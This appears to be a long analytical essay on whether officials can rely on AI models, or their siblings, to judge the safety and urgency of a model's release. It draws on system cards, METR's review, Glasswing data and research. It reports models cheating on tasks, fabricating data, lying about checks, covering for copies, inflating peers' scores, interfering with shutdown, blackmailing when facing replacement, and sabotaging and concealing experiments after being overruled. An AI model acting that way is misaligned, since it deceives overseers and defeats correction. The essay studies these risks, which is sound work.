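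The second reason is circular if the evidence relied on software the model had worked on, since a misaligned model that had tampered with the tests would also have passed them. How far this applies depends on which tests Opus 4.6 repaired, which Anthropic doesn't specify in that passage. If the model worked only on the tests of its skills, the search for misaligned goals could still have been sound. Outside groups, including Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested the model.

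The first reason doesn't depend on this model's results. But it is a belief about training methods, and people form such beliefs largely by testing earlier models. If models helped with those tests too, the same doubt applies to the earlier results, though less strongly, because the earlier models were less able to hide anything.

Staff relied on Opus 4.6 because they were short of time. So when people already consider a release urgent, more of the safety evidence may depend on the model, and they will have less time to check it. This can happen even if the model gives no advice about urgency.

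### METR's outside review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's wider argument about Opus 4.6 over the following weeks. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers eight ways the model's own actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. One is sabotaging decisions inside major governments, which could include slanting the advice an official receives about a release.

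METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also accepted that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. The disagreement matters because a clean result is reassuring only if the assessment would have detected misalignment. If the chance of misalignment is 10 per cent beforehand, as in the earlier worked example, a clean result lowers it to about 1 per cent if the assessment detects nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 5 per cent if it detects half.

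METR based its doubts partly on some minor misbehaviour that it knew the assessment had missed. When it measured how long a task each model could complete, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it used different equipment and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. It also expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

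In some scenarios, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would cover for a copy of itself. It had the model monitor another copy in situations where a misaligned monitor might want to overlook the copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying in small samples, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so Anthropic was relying on one sibling to judge whether another would cover for its copy. METR pointed out that a prompt that triggers misbehaviour in one copy might also trigger it in the copies monitoring it. It recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements, so that one model's blind spot or collusion between copies would do less damage.

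Human judgement had weaknesses here too. Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them thought that better tools would make this possible within three months. METR noted that three had first said it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, which can lead colleagues to share an error even without shared training data.

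METR's review came too late to influence the release. Anthropic published its sabotage report on 10 February, according to a later edition of Anthropic's card, and METR began its official review the next day, when the model was already public. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use that had brought no major incidents, which is evidence that nobody can have before a release. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, although METR reports that the company's checks only led it to reword one minor point.

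### Mythos Preview reviews the Opus 4.7 assessment

Two months later, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview check the alignment section of the system card for Opus 4.7, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes that model as the company's most capable so far. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, and released Opus 4.7 nine days after the date of the Mythos Preview card.

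The blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* reproduces the request. Anthropic said it wanted the section to be a broadly accurate summary of its internal investigations. It asked Mythos Preview to compare a near-final draft with the staff's discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important failings. According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, the model had access to most of the company's internal Slack channels and could direct other AI agents to investigate particular points.

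Mythos Preview called the section "a fair summary" but found some of the opening points "milder" than the detailed sections or the words researchers had used during the work. It also noted that staff had prepared the assessment under time pressure, would have liked longer to explain some results, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. It advised readers to weigh the conclusions accordingly. Anthropic printed the review verbatim and broadly agreed with it, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

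The unexplained results were important. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representations of being in a test, the model deceived people slightly more often, and the increase was larger than in earlier models. In some transcripts it made up data, and in one kind of case it inserted fake vulnerabilities into code after failing to find real ones. Anthropic considered the overall effect modest but moderately concerning, because some of the model's honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test. Mythos Preview was therefore right to draw attention to this weakness, though doing so took little independence because Anthropic had already identified the open questions.

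The request also limited what the review could find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic asked whether the section matched its internal findings, not whether those findings were right. If every researcher at the company had missed a fault in Opus 4.7, even a perfect reviewer could have approved the draft.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended this kind of use in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders can't read a company's private messages, but a model whose character is widely understood can read them and report. Thomas thinks it is easier to trust that a company hasn't lied about a model's answer than to trust the company's own judgement on a messy question when it is under pressure to reach a particular answer. This is a good argument if the worry is that the developer's staff have presented their results too favourably, but it is weaker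 if the worry is that the developer's models share a hidden fault, because the reviewing model may have it too.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and checking whether Mythos Preview's verdict changed. Anthropic could, for example, delete the passage on test awareness from one version and play down the misuse results in another. If the model approved every version, its approval would not be evidence that the original summary was reasonable. If it caught most of the changes, readers would learn how large an omission has to be before the model detects it.

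Past incidents with Mythos Preview gave reasons to run such a check. Those Mowshowitz lists include one in which the model invented an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing, and another in which it skipped an easy check and lied about it. Individual incidents don't establish how often a model does this, but a reviewer that did it here could have approved a draft without comparing it with anything.

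### Later cards and tests by a rival

Anthropic has made the practice, which was new in April, a regular part of its release documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, both have a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different arrangement in 2025, when each tested the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for comparison. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could complete the tests. OpenAI welcomed the results as outside confirmation that o3 was robust in a range of difficult scenarios, and said they also identified several areas for improvement.

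A rival has a motive to find faults, which a developer's own staff may lack. But these models were already public, so no release depended on the outcome. The testers also used each other's models through an API, without access to private discussions like those Mythos Preview could read. An official would want a reviewer who is independent and has inside knowledge, but each reviewer in these two cases had mainly one of those advantages.

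### Traits that siblings inherit

A second opinion is useful if the reviewer can be right when the model under review is wrong. A sibling model often can't be, because the developer may have made the same mistakes with both models.

Anthropic discovered one such mistake in its own training. Mowshowitz, citing the Opus 4.7 card, reports that an error let the training process take account of the model's written reasoning in 7.8 per cent of episodes. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad intentions. The same error affected Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it taught these models to hide something, Mythos Preview had been taught the same thing when it reviewed the alignment evidence on Opus 4.7.

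Traits can also pass from model to model through data in which people can't see them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right numerical format and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. Although the data never mentioned owls, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12 per cent before this training to more than 60 per cent afterwards.

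They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. A developer who inspected that data for bad content would have found only numbers. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1 per cent for control students.

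The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the versions that developers start from when they train models for particular behaviour. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same internal settings as the teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, will move the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

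Anthropic discloses in its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that both learned partly from synthetic data generated by other models. The descriptions of training don't name those models. If Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 started from different weights than the models that generated their data, they probably didn't pick up traits through hidden patterns in that data, but they could still have picked up opinions and habits from its visible content. To judge whether two models are independent, an official therefore needs to know each model's training data and starting weights, which its product name doesn't reveal.

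### Errors that unrelated models share

Models from different developers have less in common, but they also learn from much of the same public writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task that involved screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

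Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. The rival models good enough to assess a frontier model may therefore be the most likely to share its mistakes.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this. In a simplified form it is

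similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models with those accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and would agree on a wrong answer about 1 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy explains, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to its answers.

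With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. They also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. So a sibling reviewer is a problem partly because it misses the same errors as the model it reviews, and partly because it gives higher scores to answers that reflect its own way of reasoning.

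### How much ten siblings are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose that n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k fully independent reviewers would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

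k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten siblings with r = 0.7, this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4.

| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

However many reviewers the official adds, their effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.7, a thousand siblings are equivalent to about 1.43 independent opinions. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1.67, so the official would do better to consult those two.

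The person who consults the siblings also cannot see the error they share. Suppose each of the ten siblings estimates how many months a foreign rival is behind, with a typical error of four months. Because they share so much of that error, their answers will differ from one another by only about 2.2 months. An official who took them for independent sources would calculate from this spread that the average was accurate to within about 0.7 months, when its typical error is about 3.4. The official would then think a two-month lead was far better established than it was.

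The correlation of 0.7 is only an illustration. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60 per cent is a rate of agreement between wrong answers, which isn't the same as r, and exam questions may be a poor guide to threat analyses. The right value also depends on the question. Siblings might make different arithmetic errors and still share a strong bias about which country is ahead. If they are all misaligned in a way that favours release, r is close to 1 for judgements of urgency, and nine more "urgent" reports add almost nothing to the first.

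### Models that favour or protect other models

The formula assumes errors are accidental, but a reviewer might also favour its own work or that of related models, intentionally or not.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to judge their own summaries of news articles and those written by other models and by people. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew. This suggests that removing the author's name from a threat analysis won't prevent favouritism, because the reviewer may recognise the style.

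Anthropic tests its models for this kind of bias because it uses them as graders. Mowshowitz thinks the method in the Opus 4.7 card no longer works. He objects that it relies on misleading the model about what it is judging, and he thinks a Claude model would probably recognise even a distinct variant of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, as related to it. He would instead have the Claude model rate transcripts from Claude and from other developers' models, then compare its ratings with those of a different judge. If the two judges rank the other developers' models alike but only Claude rates Claude highly, that reveals the bias without deceiving the model. The second judge may also be biased, so a few human ratings would help.

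A model might go further than preferring another model's prose and try to protect that model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 would sabotage safety research designed to adjust the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models. It was concerned that a model might have learned to preserve its successors' capabilities as well as its own. A model might also openly refuse to help. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage that METR quotes, that earlier models had sometimes declined to help with safety research, especially in AISI's tests, and it reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. Refusal delays the developer, but it is a milder problem than sabotage because staff can see it, while they may never notice that a reviewer is doing the work slightly badly.

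*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports protective behaviour in models from several developers. The researchers placed models in staged scenarios where another model faced shutdown, and told them about their past dealings with it. Without being instructed to protect it, some inflated its score in an assessment or interfered with the shutdown, and they did so more readily if it had cooperated with them before. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have recognised this. The behaviour also need not reflect anything like loyalty. A model might have learned it from stories about robots that save their friends, but an inflated score could mislead an official who relies on it whatever the cause.

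If models can favour others they have merely worked with, a rival developer's model isn't automatically neutral either. If an office has its two AI systems collaborate for months and then asks one to assess the other, their work together may bias the assessment.

### A copy, a predecessor and a rival's model

The possible reviewers fail in different ways, so each can be useful for some tasks.

| Reviewer | What it can still catch | What it is likely to miss |
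|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model under review | Slips, contradictions, claims that the cited documents don't support | Any fault in the model's aims or in what it learned |
| A predecessor | Faults that first appeared in the newer model | Faults from shared training; deception that is too clever for it |
| A rival developer's model | Faults from one developer's methods; favouritism towards its own models | Errors that both learned from public sources; anything it has no access to |

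A copy is the weakest check on a model's trustworthiness, but it costs little to run and can catch errors. If a threat analysis states that a rival has 40,000 chips and cites a report that gives 14,000, a fresh copy will probably catch the discrepancy. An official could also test the model's consistency by giving one copy the evidence in a different order, or asking another for the best case for waiting, and seeing whether the estimate of the rival's lead changes. A large change would show that the original estimate was fragile, but an estimate that stays the same could still be wrong.

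A predecessor has a longer record. After a year of wide use, people may have discovered its main faults, and it can't have acquired a fault that arose only in its successor's training. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 spots the warning signs in Agent-4 for roughly this reason. But the successor may be better at hiding things than the predecessor is at finding them, and the predecessor's advantage as a reviewer depends on how much has changed between the two. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large enough that good behaviour in the older model gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Such changes give the older model some independence as a reviewer, but they also make its clean record less relevant to the newer model.

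A predecessor may also have a stake in its successor. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more often prioritizes having ways to give input, such as being consulted on its successor's development. This may be harmless and even useful, but a reviewer with views about the next model's future isn't disinterested.

A rival's model is the best of the three at catching faults that come from a single developer's training, provided that it isn't secretly related to the model under review, like Deep-1. If the two are unrelated, the official can reasonably hope that a hidden loyalty or a flawed training method in one is absent from the other.

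Using an unrelated model as the reviewer is more likely to help with judging safety than with judging urgency. Two otherwise unrelated American models may both have learned about a Chinese laboratory from the same newspaper reports, think-tank papers and leaked estimates. If those sources exaggerate the laboratory's progress, both models will exaggerate it too, even though neither is covering for the other. To find the mistake, an official has to check the evidence behind those sources.

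## What an urgency judgement consists of, and which parts can be checked

A case for haste contains several claims, and people can check some of them far more easily than others. Delay is too dangerous only if all five of these are true:

1. A threat exists.
2. It will arrive by a certain date, soon enough for the delay to matter.
3. Releasing this model would reduce it.
4. Nothing else would reduce it in time.
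5. The harm of delay exceeds the harm of a bad release.

A briefing might spend ten pages on the threat and one sentence on the alternatives. If the official considers the claims one at a time, it is easier to see which ones have little support.

| Claim | What people can check without the model | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | Whether engineers can reproduce a software flaw; satellite pictures; reports from victims | Secret programmes and intentions |
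| It will arrive by a certain date | How rivals' public models score on tests; chip shipments; how the forecaster's earlier dates turned out | The date itself |
| Release would reduce it | What a small group of users manages to fix with the model | Whether attackers would gain more than defenders |
| Nothing else would in time | What older models achieve with the same budget; what the people doing the work say they lack | What others could organise before the date |
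| Delay is worse than a bad release | Losses from earlier delays and earlier failures | How likely the model is to be misaligned, and how bad that would be |

In the earlier worked example, the official gave a probability of 0.20 to D, the claim that delay would be dangerous. D combines everything in the list except the final comparison of harms. Suppose the official is 90 per cent sure that the threat is real, and gives a 60 per cent chance to each of three further claims, assuming the ones before it are true: the threat will arrive during the delay, release would reduce it, and nothing else would. Multiplying these gives about 0.19. If engineers then prove that the threat is real, the probability rises only to 0.22. Proof that it would arrive during the delay would raise the probability to 0.32, but laboratory tests cannot prove when it will arrive.

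### The bugs that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's staff made this urgency argument to support limited access, and they withheld the model from the public. But Mythos Preview found the flaws and gave them their first severity ratings, so it supplied much of the evidence for the threat.

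Outsiders can check much of that evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated system and asking the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible flaws, and wrote a report with steps for reproducing any bug it found. Most of the bugs they describe involve a program misusing its memory, which a standard tool called Address Sanitizer detects without any AI. One bug was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it, and anyone with an unpatched copy can try the attack.

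Most of the findings were still secret, because more than 99 per cent of the bugs had no patch yet. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document. The code changes if anyone alters the document, so when Anthropic releases the document, readers can confirm that the company had it in April. Until then, readers have to take Anthropic's word that the bug was real and serious, because the hash doesn't show either.

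How severe a bug is can be harder to check than whether it exists, because severity depends on who uses the software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty part. By April, contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave results for 1,752 reported bugs in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Outside security firms assessed nearly all of them and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were both real and of high or critical severity.

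Software maintainers gave lower ratings still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Among findings rated by both, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, and maintainers may prefer not to call their own bugs critical. The figures of 89, 62 and 51 per cent also come from different samples, so they don't show a trend. Still, an official who had multiplied the model's ratings by the number of bugs would have overestimated the threat considerably. Garrity suspects that the model rated the bugs generically, without expert instructions on how to judge severity, so its high ratings need not mean that it was trying to get itself released.

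### When attackers would catch up

Reproducing a bug doesn't show when attackers will have a model that can find it. In April, Anthropic wrote only that this would not take long. In June, it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but gave no method for the estimate (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The security executive Alex Stamos estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up in about six months.

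These are informed judgements that people can score later, though scoring them isn't simple. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. By June OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber tests. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that the version Glasswing partners received was much better at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. So the six-month estimate was too long when measured against the early version, but may have been about right when measured against the later one.

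The date also depends on which attackers the official has in mind. According to Just Security, at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the same man could now do it with a free model on his own computer. For that kind of crime the date has already passed, and Uren wants governments to concentrate on better defences.

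### Whether the model was what defenders lacked

Finding a bug protects nobody until someone fixes it. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical bugs to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Much of Anthropic's 90-day period for repairs had yet to run, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Months later, Garrity counted 202 fixed bugs in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings the company claimed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed bugs, and he could not reconcile the two numbers.

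Wider access to a better bug-finder would do little in the short run for volunteers with a long queue of repairs. It could do more for companies that repair their own code. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. An official could learn which group matters more, without relying on an AI model, by asking both what is holding them up.

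Defenders might also have done much of this work without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI looked at 21 large organisations and found that their serious vulnerability reports in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level. The rise coincided with both the new model and up to 100 million dollars in credits for using it. Older models with the same funding might have found many of the same bugs. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited internet software that AI tools had already scanned, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would settle the matter.

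Epoch AI's view is more measured. I think giving an older model the same code and budget, and having people count the real bugs, would easily show which of the two views is better supported. Even without that comparison, Epoch AI found good evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check each report. It also estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Those tests mostly measure exploit writing, a skill that helps an attacker more than it helps a maintainer with a backlog.

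### How far behind a rival is

When a release is called urgent because of a rival's progress, the date in the judgement becomes the number of months the rival is behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has the clearest method for measuring this lag. AISI gave cyber tests to open and closed models, found which earlier closed models had performed about as well as the new open ones, and counted the months between their releases. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data on general ability and estimated a lag of 4 to 8 months.

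Other estimates compare countries. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, puts American models "at least several months ahead" and calls such estimates necessarily uncertain.

| Source | Who is behind whom | Lag in months | Basis |
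|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tests | Two open models behind closed ones | 4–7 | Its own tests, matched by release date |
| AISI, trends report | Open models behind closed ones | 4–8 | External data on general ability |
| IAPS | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 | An existing estimate |
| Anthropic | Chinese developers behind American ones | "At least several" | Existing estimates |
| Stamos, in Platformer | Open models behind Mythos | About 6 | An expert's forecast |

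The estimates cluster around half a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Many leading open models are Chinese, but Anthropic notes that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private. Tests of open models would miss those. Some of the estimates may also draw on the same data, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

The choice of test also affects how close a rival appears. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model could not manage the hardest levels of exploit writing. An official who saw only the results of easier tests would think the rival was closer than these results suggest.

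The measured lag also depends on the choice of starting date. Anthropic began using a version of Mythos internally on 24 February and gave it to Glasswing partners on 7 April. A lag counted from the later date is six weeks shorter, a large difference when the whole lead is about six months.

### Whether a close rival makes release urgent

Suppose a rival is five months behind, and an official delays a public release by one month. The developer loses sales, and the public loses a month's use of the model. But if the developer keeps training new models and using this one internally, its technical lead is still about five months. The lead would shrink if the developer had to stop development for that month. A briefing that warns of a shrinking lead should therefore specify which activity the delay would stop.

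Release can even help the rival. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. This is easier when the American model is open to the public. To keep the lead, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chip exports, action against distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad. It hopes that the first two could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, measures other than an early release could reduce the threat, though perhaps not within the few weeks that an official has.

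People can check parts of an urgency judgement without an AI model. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and analysts can compare those numbers with factory output and shipments. The comparison is worth making because Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

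The paper still makes a serious case that time matters. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. A state could field a new military capability within weeks. But Anthropic also concedes that a close race would push companies to release models faster, without prudent safety measures.

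### The case against delaying public release

Even some people who worry a great deal about misaligned AI argue against delay. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes, a blog linked to *AI 2027*, describes how a takeover might happen. A company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor. If the first model is misaligned, it can pass its aims on to the successor before the public has access to either. By the time someone checks the successor before public release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre officials in the political struggle over its release.

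On this view, a delay that applies only to the public is misplaced. It also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. A few people then hold more of the power, society has less time to react, and outside safety researchers work with older models. The post's author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term by giving defenders a head start. The author also concedes that public release speeds up other companies' AI research, and considers this plausibly its biggest drawback. The author still concludes, though far from confidently, that public release should not be delayed unless development and internal use are slowed too. An official could satisfy that condition by stopping all three while the tests run. The argument therefore supports adding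 an earlier check, before a company uses a model for its own research, more than it supports skipping the check before public release.

### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) illustrates the comparison of harms with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Nobody sane would accept. Häggström argues that releasing ever more advanced AI resembles the jump, except that nobody knows the probability of disaster, everyone on Earth could die, and the developers haven't asked the people they are putting at risk.

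He puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show before release that the risk is small, though not zero, since even crossing a street carries some risk. He also warns against setting a tolerable risk for each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model carried that risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly less than half. An official who approves one urgent release after another could allow that much total risk without ever approving a release with a risk above 2 per cent.

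The taxi example works because five minutes matter so little. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the jump would be a harder choice, and people who argue for haste usually think delay is similarly dangerous. AI Futures Notes holds that delay can raise the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic fears a world in which an authoritarian state leads. Häggström responds only briefly to the worry about China, saying that its leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This addresses the fear that China would race recklessly towards extinction, but not the fear that it would use a well-controlled model for repression.

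Häggström's point about consent is stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a case for launching superintelligence rapidly, citing radical life extension among the benefits. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to imposing such a gamble on people who would refuse it, even if someone else has calculated that it is good for them. Likewise, an official can't determine how much risk the public should bear by asking for a better threat analysis.

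### Whether to wait another month

With numbers for the harms, the official can compare waiting with release. Suppose a month of testing would catch half of all misaligned models. Releasing a misaligned model costs 100 units of harm, and a month's delay costs 10 if the danger is real. Then

expected harm that testing prevents = 0.5 × P(M) × 100,

expected harm of the delay = P(D) × 10.

The probabilities are those of the earlier worked example, in which a misaligned model always reports "urgent".

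| The official | P(D) | P(M) | Harm that testing prevents | Harm of the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| Simply believes the report | 0.69 | 0.10 | 5 | 6.9 | Release |
| Updates both beliefs | 0.54 | 0.30 | 15 | 5.4 | Wait |

If the official simply believes the report, as if it came from an independent source, the decision changes from waiting to releasing. Updating both beliefs instead gives the official a stronger reason to wait than before the report arrived.

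Whether to wait also depends on how good the test is. Häggström doubts that present tests would catch a model clever enough to deceive its testers, and for that reason calls the procedure largely circular. For the official who updates both beliefs, waiting a month is worthwhile if testing catches more than about 18 per cent of misaligned models. Below that, waiting does more harm than good unless the official uses the month to improve the tests.

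Under this calculation, waiting is worthwhile only for a limited time. Suppose the model passes the first month's tests, and each further month would catch half of the misaligned models that remain. The chance of misalignment has then fallen to 0.18, and a second month would prevent 8.8 units of harm, against a loss of 6.1 from the delay. If the model passes again, a third month would prevent only 4.8 units, against a loss of 6.4, so the official should release it. In practice, the misaligned models that pass early tests are probably the hardest to catch, so later months are less useful and a clean record is less reassuring.

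The official may also doubt that a misaligned model would always report "urgent". With the other figures unchanged, waiting for the first month is still better if such a model would report "urgent" more than about 34 per cent of the time. An aligned model in the example does so 26 per cent of the time, counting both real dangers and false alarms. A misaligned model would therefore need to report "urgent" only about 8 percentage points more often than an aligned one for waiting to be better.

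## Whether models slant advice in their own favour, and how officials weigh it

Nobody has measured whether, or by how much, a real model would exaggerate the urgency of its own release. But researchers have put models in staged situations where something the models might value was at stake, and others have tested how far people follow a machine's advice.

### Models that face replacement

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that the company had changed direction and would replace it that day with a model that shared the new aims, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15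 per cent. Some models also misbehaved when they faced only the threat of replacement or only the conflict over aims, but none did when they faced neither.

In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 came close to arguing from urgency on its own behalf. Minutes before its scheduled shutdown, it emailed the executive with the subject line "Urgent: Critical National Security Implications of 5pm Transition". The email relied mainly on a threat, hinting at the affair, but the subject line presented the model's replacement as a danger to the country. The model had instructions to promote American competitiveness, so it may have been following them rather than looking for a pretext, and the executive couldn't have told which from the email.

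These rates describe models with few other options. Anthropic wrote the emails to imply that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. Models usually preferred an ethical way to pursue their goals when they had one. When an official asks about a foreign rival, the model could slant its estimate, which is much easier than blackmail. A model's blackmail rate could therefore overstate or understate how likely it is to give a dishonest estimate.

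Lynch, Hughes and colleagues followed up with newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). The scenarios usually involved a conflict over the model's values or the treatment of another model, and seldom a threat to the model's own survival. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that it believes would stop another model from withdrawing consent to its training. The project lead overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them, for example by replacing the key data with zeros and reporting success. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, in one run. Open interference was more common. Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.
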